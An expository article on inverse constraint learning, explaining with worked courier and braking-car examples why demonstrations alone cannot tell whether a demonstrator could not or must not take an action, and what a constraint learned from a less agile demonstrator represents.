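# Infeasible or forbidden: how a demonstrator's limits distort the constraints a learner infers

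## What does a learner conclude from what a demonstrator never does?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a computer system, the learner, picks up a task from recordings of a person or machine that already performs it. In constraint inference, the learner watches this demonstrator and estimates which states or actions are forbidden. Researchers also call this inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It is useful because people find many constraints hard to write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who choose their speed and minimum gap to the next car based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. Nobody has a formula for these choices, but a learner can use existing recordings of motorway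 traffic.

A learner infers constraints mostly from what such recordings lack. If drivers never come within two metres of the car ahead, although doing so would save them time, a learner can infer that a rule may forbid it. But people also leave things undone for reasons unrelated to rules. The car may be too slow, or the driver may lack the skill or not know that the option exists.

### A small navigation task

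Suppose a courier takes parcels from a building's mail room to an office on the far side. The courier's position is the state, and each move to a neighbouring position is an action. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each move, here always −1, so that quicker deliveries score better. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and a policy is the courier's way of choosing an action in each state. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

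For simplicity, suppose only three trajectories lead to the office: through a stairwell in four moves, along a corridor in five, or across the yard in eight. The learner watches ten deliveries, and the courier takes the corridor every time.

One possible explanation is that the courier wants something other than speed. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this approach. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good.

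Constraint inference usually takes the reward as known and looks for a prohibition that explains why the demonstrator gets less reward than it could. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, so a learner that had to infer both could not determine either. Assuming a known reward is often reasonable because, as Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) observe in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, most tasks have the form "do this, but not in these ways", and designers can usually write down the first half easily.

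### Scobee and Sastry's method, step by step

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem in a way that much of the later work adopts. They start from a nominal model, which is the learner's model of the task before it adds any constraints. This model lists the actions available in each state. It may be a generic model that covers many agents of a kind, or a baseline model of one particular system from a time when its behaviour was well understood. A candidate constraint covers a single state, a single action, or a feature (some property that a state and action can have, such as crossing a painted floor). Adding a constraint means deleting the actions that violate it from the list. If this leaves a state with no permitted action, they also delete the actions that lead there for certain, and they repeat this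 until nothing changes.

Next the learner needs a prediction of what the demonstrator would do if the nominal model were complete. Scobee and Sastry take theirs from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) · 1(ξ) / Z

R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. The indicator 1(ξ) equals 1 if the model allows the trajectory and 0 otherwise. The number β ≥ 0 measures how strictly the demonstrator pursues reward. At β = 0 every allowed trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best one approaches 1. Researchers call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are more likely but not certain. Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(βR(ξ)) over all trajectories the model allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities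 add up to 1. The formula remains standard; *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents it as the distribution that matches the expert's average behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible.

With β = 1, the courier's three routes have weights e^−4, e^−5 and e^−8, or about 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0003, which sum to Z = 0.0254. The learner therefore expects the stairwell on 72% of deliveries, the corridor on 27% and the yard on 1%. Ten corridor deliveries in a row have a probability of about 1.7 in a million, so the model is missing something.

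The partition function sums only over the trajectories that a constraint C allows, so Scobee and Sastry write it as Z(C). If C rules out the stairwell, Z(C) drops to 0.0071, the corridor's probability rises to 95%, and the probability of the ten deliveries rises to about 62%. If C rules out the yard instead, Z(C) hardly changes, and the probability of the deliveries stays at 2 in a million.

In general, if all constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most likely is the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstration. The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so the learner can vary only C. If C excludes even one demonstration, the probability of the whole set is zero. Otherwise that probability is the product of the demonstrations' weights divided by Z(C)^N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so a smaller Z(C) makes them more probable. If C removes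 trajectories that together had probability p under the nominal model, then Z(C) = (1 − p)Z, and the demonstrations become 1/(1 − p)^N times as probable. For the stairwell, p is 0.72, so the factor is about 3.6 for one delivery and 350,000 for ten.

Taken literally, this rule leads a learner that can choose any set of constraints to forbid everything it has not seen. For the courier, closing both the stairwell and the yard makes the ten deliveries certain. Scobee and Sastry discuss two remedies, a library of plausible constraints and a penalty on size, but use a third. Their algorithm adds one minimal constraint at a time, always the one that covers the most remaining probability, and stops when the next one would bring predictions too little closer to the observations. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree, and in their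 experiments they require an improvement of more than 0.1. For the courier, closing the stairwell reduces the divergence from 1.33 to 0.05. Closing the yard could reduce it by at most another 0.05, so the algorithm stops with one constraint. Constraints chosen greedily in this way may cover less probability than the best combination of the same size, but Scobee and Sastry prove that they always cover at least 63% as much.

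The first test of the method used a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three kinds, and those it selected matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence was almost no evidence of a ban. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the algorithm could match the data closely and still select many constraints that did not exist.

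In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned a baseline reward model from people who crossed the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it also marked three squares where there was no obstacle.

### The demonstrator could have done otherwise

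Every step of this procedure depends on a claim about what the demonstrator can do. The nominal model lists the stairwell as available to the courier. Because the stairwell is also quick, the exponential formula gives it 72% of the probability. It therefore makes up most of Z, so closing it greatly raises the probability of the routes the courier did take.

If the courier has a loaded trolley, the stairwell is infeasible, though nobody has forbidden it. A nominal model that accounted for the trolley would have excluded the stairwell from the start. Z would have been 0.0071 before any inference, and the learner would have expected the corridor 95% of the time. The ten deliveries would have needed no further explanation, so the algorithm would have stopped without adding a constraint. The deliveries are the same in both cases, so the factor of 350,000 in favour of a closed stairwell came entirely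 from wrongly modelling the stairwell as feasible. More data does not correct the mistake, because the factor grows with N and exceeds a hundred billion after twenty deliveries.

Researchers know that they rely on this premise, and some state it explicitly. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe the aim as finding the constraints that rule out high-reward behaviour which the expert "could have taken but chose not to". Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, make "could have" precise by considering only trajectories that outperform the demonstration and respect the demonstrator's known dynamics and control limits. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, instead estimate the dynamics from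 the expert's own movements. They use the fitted model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat that behaviour as evidence of where the constraint lies. The inference therefore depends on how accurately the model captures what the expert could have done.

In the walking experiment, Scobee and Sastry assume that "the humans' motion is unrestrained". This assumption is fair there because people had already crossed the floor when it was empty. A generic nominal model built without such a record gives no similar evidence that a demonstrator can move freely.

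Papers word this conclusion differently. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, places that no expert visited "must be unsafe". In the later survey by Liu and colleagues, a learner on a grid concludes that an unvisited region "must be infeasible". Anwar and colleagues use a cartoon of two bridges, where the lower one has a lion on it but the learner's simulator does not include the lion. The learner sees the expert take the longer way round and infers that "for some unknown reason" the lower bridge is to be avoided. This is the most accurate wording of the three, because the expert's path shows that something kept the expert off the bridge, but a lion, a locked gate or a by-law would each have produced the same path.

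### A speed limit and a weak engine

Scobee and Sastry explicitly group these causes together by defining constraints as behaviours that the nominal model allows but that would be "infeasible or prohibited for the underlying system being modeled". In their example, a generic model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A specific car on a specific road may never exceed 100 km/h because that is the legal limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because its engine cannot. Both limits count as constraints, since no recording of this car on this road would show it breaking either.

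Pooling the two limits does no harm when predicting that car on that road. The time the car will take to reach the next junction, for example, depends on both limits but not on which of them is the law. Telling them apart would take further information and would not improve the predictions.

The difference matters when the constraints are applied to another car or another road. Suppose a second car on the same road has an engine that can manage 8 m/s². The speed limit still applies, but the ceiling of 4 m/s² does not, because it came from the first car's engine. A controller that inherited this ceiling would make the second car join fast traffic more slowly than it needs to. If the first car moves to a road with a limit of 130 km/h, its acceleration ceiling still applies but the old speed limit does not. Where each constraint applies therefore depends on its cause, which a pooled set does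 not record. An engineer who noticed the second car's slow acceleration and discarded the whole set would discard the speed limit as well.

Anwar and colleagues transferred learned constraints between robots, reasoning that constraints are often part of the environment, as when all vehicles must keep to the same speed limit. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and applied it to a simple Point robot and a copy of Ant with two legs disabled, both of which then performed at expert level. Constraints from two comparison methods also kept the new robots free of violations, but the robots earned less reward than robots given no constraint, apparently because those methods had forbidden too much.

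This is a real success for one kind of constraint. The true constraint was a boundary that the experimenters drew across the floor behind the robot, because Ant moves backwards more easily than forwards. The demonstrator could cross the line and would have gained by doing so. The experiment did not test the second car's situation, in which a behavior is missing from the demonstrations because the demonstrator can't do it, although the recipient can.

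Tests in this field tend to use constraints that the researchers added themselves. Liu and colleagues point out in their benchmark paper that nobody knows the exact constraints real drivers obey, so an inferred constraint cannot be checked against real recordings. They therefore add constraints to simulated environments and train experts to respect them, which means that the correct constraint is always a prohibition. High scores on such a benchmark are good evidence that a method finds prohibitions when the nominal model includes the expert's limits, but little evidence of what the method does when the model leaves those limits out.

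### Five reasons for an absent action

At least five facts could explain why the courier never uses the stairwell, so "infeasible or prohibited" is also an incomplete list. These facts call for different behaviour from a learner that will later make deliveries itself.

| Reason | In the courier's case | What follows for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | A rule of the building keeps couriers out of the stairwell | Stay out, if the rule covers the learner too |
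| Infeasible | The trolley cannot go down stairs | Use the stairs if the learner can manage them |
| Too risky at the demonstrator's skill | The courier could carry the parcels down but would often drop one | Use the stairs if the learner is steadier |
| Unnoticed | The courier does not know where the stairwell leads | Use the stairs |
| Not needed | The stairs would save the courier nothing | Use them when a different errand makes them worthwhile |

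Scobee and Sastry's method guards against the last of these mistakes. An action that the demonstrator had little reason to take has low probability under the nominal model, so its absence is only weak evidence of a constraint, as with the diagonal move in the grid and the yard in the courier's building. How well this works depends on how accurate the assumed reward is. If the courier dislikes noise and the stairwell is noisy, a learner that assumes the courier cares only about speed will infer that the stairwell is forbidden, when the courier merely prefers to avoid it.

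It has no such defence against the other confusions. Whether the courier is forbidden to use the stairwell, is pushing a trolley, has unsteady hands or doesn't know about the stairwell, the data will lack the same trips, and the nominal model predicted that most trips would go that way. Lack of skill and lack of knowledge are harder to guard against, because a nominal model can be right about the courier's body and still be wrong. A model that treats every trip downstairs as a success will overrate the stairwell for a courier who drops one parcel in three. If a courier has never opened the stairwell door, the choice set (the options the courier actually chose among) held two routes rather than three, so the courier never rejected the stairwell.

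A demonstrator can also have several reasons for never doing something. A courier with a trolley may work in a building that forbids using the stairwell. The deliveries are then no evidence of the rule, because they would have looked the same without it. Under some conditions, a learner can't tell the explanations apart however many more deliveries it sees.

A single delivery by the stairwell would be far more informative, because it would show that this courier can get down the stairs and knows where they lead. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would then drop the stairwell constraint, because it accepts only constraints that every demonstration satisfies. That could also be wrong, since the courier may have broken the rule that day. Scobee and Sastry list this intolerance of occasional violations as a limitation of their method.

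## Why can demonstrations alone fail to separate "could not" from "must not"?

Inability and prohibition look the same in a recording because both remove options from the demonstrator's choice. The recording shows only what the demonstrator chose from the remaining options, not why the others were removed. A brief proof makes this precise.

### Only the difference matters

In each state s, let K(s) be the set of actions the demonstrator can execute and C(s) the set of actions the rules forbid. A demonstrator who obeys the rules chooses from K minus C, the actions in K(s) that are not in C(s). Suppose for now that the demonstrator knows about every action in K and that each one always succeeds.

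The standard model of choice then depends on K and C only through this difference. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In both fields, the usual probability of choosing action a in state s is

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ e^(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum is over the feasible actions a′ in that state. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and then continuing to choose in the same way, and σ measures how random the choices are. This is Boltzmann-rational choice applied to one action at a time, with 1/σ in place of β.

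For an obedient demonstrator, the feasible actions in this formula are K minus C. Q also depends on later choices, which also come from K minus C in the later states. So if two pairs (K, C) and (K′, C′) have the same difference in every state, they give the same values, the same choice probabilities and the same probability for every possible recording.

No inference method can solve this problem from the demonstrations alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general argument for reward functions: if two hypotheses give the data the same distribution, no estimator based only on those data can distinguish them. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Here that ratio is 1 however many trips are observed, so the odds do not change. Demonstrations from one demonstrator in one environment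 can therefore identify at most K minus C, not K and C separately. Qadri and colleagues prove a related equivalence between the states that count as failures and the states from which failure is unavoidable.

If the demonstrator obeys the rules, every action it takes is both possible and permitted. These actions belong to K minus C, where K is the set of actions the demonstrator can take and C is the set of forbidden actions. An action missing from K minus C may be possible but forbidden, impossible but permitted, or both impossible and forbidden. With three possibilities for each action, ten missing actions leave 3^10, or 59,049, pairs of K and C that fit the behaviour equally well.

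Scobee and Sastry count both infeasible and forbidden actions as constraints, so they do not need to choose among these pairs. Their algorithm looks for actions that are in the nominal model but not in K minus C. A learner that treats the result as a list of prohibitions also assumes that the demonstrator could have done everything in the nominal model.

A learner can work just as well from the opposite assumption, that every limit is physical. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a helper robot that watches two other robots carry an object together. One of the two has a physical limit that the helper doesn't know about, such as a joint that turns only part of the way. The helper scores each candidate limit (there are 172 with two fixed robot arms) by how well it predicts both robots' movements, then takes over from the unimpaired robot on a new task. Ye and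 colleagues point out that a demonstration shows what a robot did "but not what it could have done", so a missing movement may be infeasible or simply unnecessary.

They don't consider that it may be forbidden, because their simulations contain no rules. If a safety rule kept the robot from turning a joint past a certain angle, their method would infer a physical limit at that angle. Watching the robot's unimpaired partner would not correct the mistake. The partner compensates for what the robot doesn't do, which helps to distinguish a limit from a lack of need. But it would compensate in the same way for a movement that a rule forbids, because its best response depends on what the robot does, not why.

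### The courier and the gate

To see how this affects a learner's beliefs, suppose the courier now has only two routes. The route through a gate takes four moves, so it is worth −4, and the route round the gate takes eight, so it is worth −8. The courier always goes round.

There may be a rule against using the gate, or the courier's trolley may be too wide for it. The courier may also not know that the gate opens. Lack of knowledge is not part of K or C, but it reduces the courier's options in the same way, so the proof covers it too. Or the courier may be free to use the gate and just happen to go round. Suppose the learner initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of "forbidden", "unable" and "unaware", and 0.7 to "free".

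With β = 1, a free courier goes round with probability e^−8 / (e^−8 + e^−4), or about 0.018. A courier who is forbidden, unable or unaware has only one route left, and takes it with probability 1. After one trip, Bayes' rule gives

P(forbidden | one trip) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.018) ≈ 0.32

"Unable" and "unaware" also rise to 0.32, while "free" falls to 0.04. The table shows what happens on further trips. Its last column is for a learner that considers only "forbidden" and "free", with the same starting odds of 1 to 7.

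| Trips, all by the long way | Forbidden, unable and unaware (each) | Free | "Forbidden", if the only alternative is "free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.0008 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.00001 | 0.99996 |

Two trips are almost enough to rule out "free", but no number of trips changes the odds among the other three explanations. The learner therefore ends with the same view it started with on whether the courier could not or must not use the gate. For example, if it had started with probabilities of 0.2 for "forbidden" and 0.1 each for "unable" and "unaware", it would have ended with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

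The learner with only two hypotheses makes a worse mistake. It correctly concludes that something keeps the courier away from the gate, but it assigns all of that probability to a prohibition, the only obstacle it can represent. In 1,000 buildings with the example's proportions, 100 forbid the gate, 100 have a courier who can't get through it, 100 have a courier who doesn't know about it and 700 have a courier who is free to use it. After two trips in each building, the learner would be 99.8% sure of a prohibition in about 300 buildings and wrong in 200 of them. A third trip would make it more confident, but it would still be wrong in those 200.

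Explicit confidence estimates do not solve this problem. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let a user choose a confidence level, say 90%, and their algorithm aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. This helps the learner avoid missing a real prohibition, but it can still infer a false one, because a constraint that also forbids a harmless gate is stricter than the true one and so satisfies the guarantee.

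Their algorithm also reports whether it needs more demonstrations, by checking whether a policy that respects the inferred constraint earns as much reward as the user wants. More demonstrations normally let the algorithm relax the constraint. In the courier example, if the user wants a reward of −4, the algorithm would report that it needs more demonstrations, but more trips by the same courier would never provide the missing evidence.

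The opposite error, underestimating a person's options, is much easier to notice. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study robots that are wrong about the options a person chose among. If the person picks an option that the robot's model excludes, the choice exposes the error, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default behaviour. If the model instead includes an option the person doesn't have, the person never does anything the model rules out. A learner that overestimates the courier's options therefore gets no comparable warning from the courier's trips.

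### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

This difficulty is more general, and also arises when a learner tries to infer what people want without knowing how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which represents their aims, and a planner p, which includes their biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, described by a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The learner observes π and tries to recover R.

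Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it can already predict every action and more data would not help. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

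One pair that fits the courier's behavior is a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always sends the courier the long way round. A second pair gives a reward of 1 for each move along the long way and 0 for any other move, with a planner that always takes the move with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the sign of the reward turns any pair that fits into another, provided the new planner reverses the sign back before doing what the original planner did. A courier who wants quick deliveries and plans well therefore behaves exactly like one who wants slow deliveries but plans so badly that the deliveries are quick.

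A learner that acts on its conclusions can do very badly. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits the demonstrated behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The artificial pairs take only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original because it adds only two changes of sign.

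They also argue that a realistic pair must be more complicated than the artificial ones, because it has to specify which parts of human behaviour are biases and how strong each bias is. They describe this argument as mostly qualitative. One objection is that human behaviour is itself complicated, so a full account of someone's aims and biases may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. Simplicity might then favour the realistic pair over the artificial ones. But it would still do little to distinguish the realistic pair from the reversed pair, because the two are about equally complicated.

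The courier's case has the same structure. "The courier can't use the gate" explains the policy through the planner, because an inability affects how the courier's aims become behaviour. "The courier mustn't use the gate" explains it through the reward, which can include a penalty large enough that the courier never breaks the rule. In both problems the behaviour depends on two unknowns together, and even complete knowledge of the behaviour is not enough to determine them.

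Constraint inference is nevertheless the easier problem, because it usually takes the main reward as known and K and C can combine in only one way. An unrestricted planner can make any behaviour fit any reward, but an obedient courier cannot walk through a locked or forbidden gate under any choice of K and C. Each observed action must therefore be both feasible and permitted. The sign-reversal trick has no counterpart here either.

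The more practical advantage is that people can often test ability separately. A building manager can measure the trolley and the gate, or ask the courier to try the gate when no rule applies. Such a test gives information about K and requires no assumptions about C. A person's planner is harder to isolate, because what people do in a test also depends on what they want, which is the other unknown.

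### Assumptions that break the tie

The proof applies to a learner that has only demonstrations from one demonstrator in one environment, and that treats K and C as arbitrary sets. Relaxing any of these conditions can help the learner tell some of the explanations apart. For example, it could compare several demonstrators or environments, or use outside knowledge such as an engineer's specification of a robot's joints. If the specification shows that the demonstrator could have made a useful movement that is missing from the demonstrations, the learner can rule out inability as the explanation.

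Assumptions about structure can help even without new recordings. Suppose the learner assumes that a courier who can open one gate can open every gate of the same design. If the courier uses such a gate elsewhere in the building, it is no longer plausible that the courier can't open this one. Ye and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply a robot's joint limits to a new task, reasoning that the limits belong to the robot.

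However, a pattern in the demonstrations can have more than one possible cause. If a warehouse worker never lifts anything heavier than 20 kg, a limit on strength or a workplace rule against lifting more would each explain every heavy load left on the floor.

The learner could also assume that people sometimes break rules. Suppose a courier who can use the gate breaks the rule on 2% of trips. If the gate is forbidden, the probability of 100 trips without using it is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. If the courier is unable to use it, the probability is 1. The odds in favour of "unable" therefore rise from even to about 7.5 to 1. But this result depends on the assumed rate of violations. If the learner assumes 2% and the courier can use the gate but never breaks rules, more trips will make the learner increasingly sure, wrongly, that the courier is unable to use it.

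Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner of preferences needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's aims or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They note that people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind. They also share assumptions about abilities. Someone who sees a courier push a loaded trolley past a staircase doesn't suspect a rule against stairs, because they already know that loaded trolleys are hard to get up stairs.

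Another remedy is to watch people on tasks where the learner already knows their goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how people behave, including how random their choices are and what they believe about the environment. The paper's own method trains a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it predicts the reward directly from new behaviour. This doesn't require a theory of how people choose, but the new behaviour must come from the same kind of demonstrator as the training examples.

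For the courier, the corresponding data would be deliveries in a building that the learner knows has no rules about routes. If the courier avoids a quicker gate there too, the learner can attribute this to ability or knowledge. It can then apply what it has learned to the first building, provided that the two gates require similar abilities and the courier knows both buildings equally well.

Assumptions of this sort need to be accurate. Schwarzer and colleagues review theoretical work showing that, in some tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of how people choose can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

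## What does a constraint learned from a less agile demonstrator represent?

A rule and a physical limit can together lead a demonstrator to avoid situations that neither would exclude alone. For example, a car travelling at speed v that decelerates at a rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, a car needs 25 m if it decelerates at 8 m/s² and 50 m if it decelerates at 4 m/s².

Suppose both cars drive towards a wall, their drivers want to reach it quickly, and the only rule is not to hit it. A state consists of the distance to the wall and the speed towards it. In a recording of the car with weaker brakes, the speed at d metres from the wall never exceeds √(8d) m/s, which is 20 m/s at 50 m, 14 m/s at 25 m and 10 m/s at 12.5 m. The car with stronger brakes can go up to √(16d) m/s, about 41% faster at every distance.

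A learner given only the weaker car's demonstrations infers a constraint against doing 20 m/s at 40 m from the wall, because the car never does this even though it would save time. The weaker car can easily reach this state by braking late, and the rule against hitting the wall doesn't forbid it, since a car 40 m away hasn't hit anything. The driver avoids the state because the weaker car would then be certain to hit the wall. The stronger car could stop from the same state with 15 m to spare.

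Learning a constraint from a less agile demonstrator is a case of embodiment mismatch, a difference between the bodies or dynamics of the demonstrator and the learner. If the learner's car brakes better than the demonstrator's, the constraint it learns reflects both the position of a wall and the braking limits of the demonstrator's car.

### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

Qadri and colleagues ask which mathematical object a constraint learner recovers in such cases. They take two candidates from control engineering. The failure set F contains the states that themselves count as violations, such as touching the wall at speed. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which a given system can no longer be sure of avoiding F:

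BRT(F) = { s : whatever the controller does, some disturbance can drive the system from s into F }

Without outside disturbances, such as wind or a slippery road, the tube is the set of states from which failure is inevitable. It always includes F, because a system in F has already failed. The two cars share a failure set, but the weaker car's tube contains every state with v² > 8d, while the stronger car's contains every state with v² > 16d.

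Qadri and colleagues prove that a demonstrator who avoids F has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. The tube contains F, so a policy that never enters the tube never enters F. The converse also holds, because no policy can guarantee staying out of F once it is in the tube. The two requirements therefore permit the same policies, so the same ones earn the most reward under each.

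The same argument covers any set that contains F and lies inside the tube. For example, a by-law might forbid driving at 20 m/s or more within 40 m of the wall. The weaker car's driver would behave the same with or without it, because every state it forbids is already in that car's tube. The stronger car's driver would have to slow down earlier. A learner therefore cannot tell from any recording of the weaker car whether the stronger car is allowed to drive at 20 m/s when it is 40 m from the wall. Qadri and colleagues can call an inherited constraint too cautious because they know the true failure set, which a learner does not.

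The proof requires a demonstrator who enters only states from which they can stay safe under any disturbance. A bolder driver might enter the tube on a windy day and come out unharmed because the wind happened to drop. The recordings would then include some of the tube's states, and the learner would not mark those states as forbidden.

### Why an idealised learner recovers the tube

The algorithm that Qadri and colleagues analyse alternates between two steps. The learner first computes the policy that earns the most reward under its current constraint, and simulates it. It then trains a classifier to tell the states this policy visits from the states the demonstrator visits, and uses the classifier as its next constraint. High scores go to states that the learner would visit and the demonstrator does not. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives a state s the score

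c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_D(s) )

Here ρ_L(s) is how often the learner's simulated policy visits s, and ρ_D(s) is how often the demonstrator does. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator 1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the demonstrator spends only 0.01% of its time there, the score rises to about 5.3. If the demonstrator never goes there, the score is infinite, and the learner treats the state as forbidden.

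Their theorem assumes that both the learner and the demonstrator get a bonus for random behaviour. Because the learner also starts with no constraint, it visits every state at least occasionally. The demonstrator occasionally visits every state outside the tube but never enters it. The score is therefore infinite in the tube and finite everywhere else, so a single round recovers the tube exactly.

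Real demonstrators aren't random enough to visit every safe state, so the theorem describes a best case. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many tasks help, because different starts and goals take the demonstrator through different states. Any safe state the demonstrations still miss will look forbidden to the learner.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested this on a variant of the Dubins car, a simplified vehicle model whose state is its position and heading. The car moves forward at a nominal speed of 0.6, and the controller can adjust its speed and turning rate. Each adjustment can range from −1.5 to 1.5 for an agile car and from −0.7 to 0.7 for a less agile one. Disturbances can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The failure set is a circular obstacle of radius 1.

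The researchers trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with different starts and goals. Separately, they calculated the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. They gave each state a number for how close the car will come to the obstacle if its controller avoids it as well as possible under the worst possible disturbance. A negative number means a collision, so the negative states form the tube.

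The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was also larger. The cars' control limits help explain why. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the disturbance can push it forwards (at most about 0.85). The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it may need room to turn away.

In the plots, both learned constraints resemble the corresponding tubes. The numerical evidence is harder to interpret. Qadri and colleagues support their theory with accuracy, precision and recall averaged over three random seeds, but according to the caption, these scores compare the learned constraints with the failure set, not the tube. They attribute the classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They stopped at about 200 tasks because the algorithm has to train a new policy for each one.

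This experiment also suggests why researchers could overlook the problem for so long. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier work commonly used agile systems. If a system can stop or turn almost instantly, its tube is barely larger than its failure set, so a learned tube looks like the obstacle itself.

### States that the demonstrator could never reach

The score can also be infinite for a reason unrelated to danger. The theorem assumes that the learner's simulated policy has the same dynamics as the demonstrator. Suppose instead that the demonstrations come from the weaker car, which has a top speed of 25 m/s, while the learner simulates the stronger, faster car it will drive. The simulated learner sometimes does 30 m/s on an open road a kilometre from the wall. The weaker car can't reach that speed, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the state looks forbidden.

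The table compares the labels that an idealised learner would give to four states.

| Distance and speed | Does the weaker car go there? | Label if the learner simulates the weaker car | Label if the learner simulates the stronger car | Could the stronger car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 20 m/s | Yes | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| 40 m, 20 m/s | No | Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes |
| 20 m, 20 m/s | No | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
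| 1,000 m, 30 m/s | No | No evidence | Unsafe | Yes |

Simulating the demonstrator's abilities corrects the label in the last row. Neither car then visits the state, so the ratio is zero over zero and the data provide no evidence about it. A real classifier would still score it, based on what it learned from other states. But the label in the second row stays wrong for the stronger car, because the weaker car would crash from there. A learner can therefore model the demonstrator perfectly and still infer a constraint that does not suit its own abilities.

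Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, build their nominal model from the demonstrator's dynamics. They divide a pendulum's possible angles and speeds into cells, simulate each available torque for a fixed time from the centre of each cell, and record which cell the pendulum reaches. The resulting model does not predict that the pendulum will move to a higher angle while it is swinging fast toward lower ones. They also sample 100 pairs of start and end states and keep the 65 in which the pendulum can get from one to the other in five seconds.

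They chose the torque limits based on the torques used in near-optimal trajectories. This is reasonable in their experiments, where the only rules concern states. It would be risky if a rule applied to the controls themselves, such as a bus company's ban on hard braking, because the learner would mistake the rule for a physical limit of the brakes.

Stocking and colleagues also suggest using constraint inference to find a demonstrator's physical limits. About 84% of people have non-specific low-back pain at some point in their lives, and the researchers hope to infer limits on a patient's individual joints from whole-body movements. The nominal model should leave out these limits so that they appear in the inferred constraint. That constraint then describes the patient's body, and it would make no sense to apply it to someone else.

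### When does the constraint suit another body?

Qadri and colleagues derive three conclusions about using a learned constraint on a different system, but don't test them in their experiment. They assume that the two systems have the same states and equations of motion, and differ only in the range of controls available. Under this assumption, a more agile system has a smaller tube.

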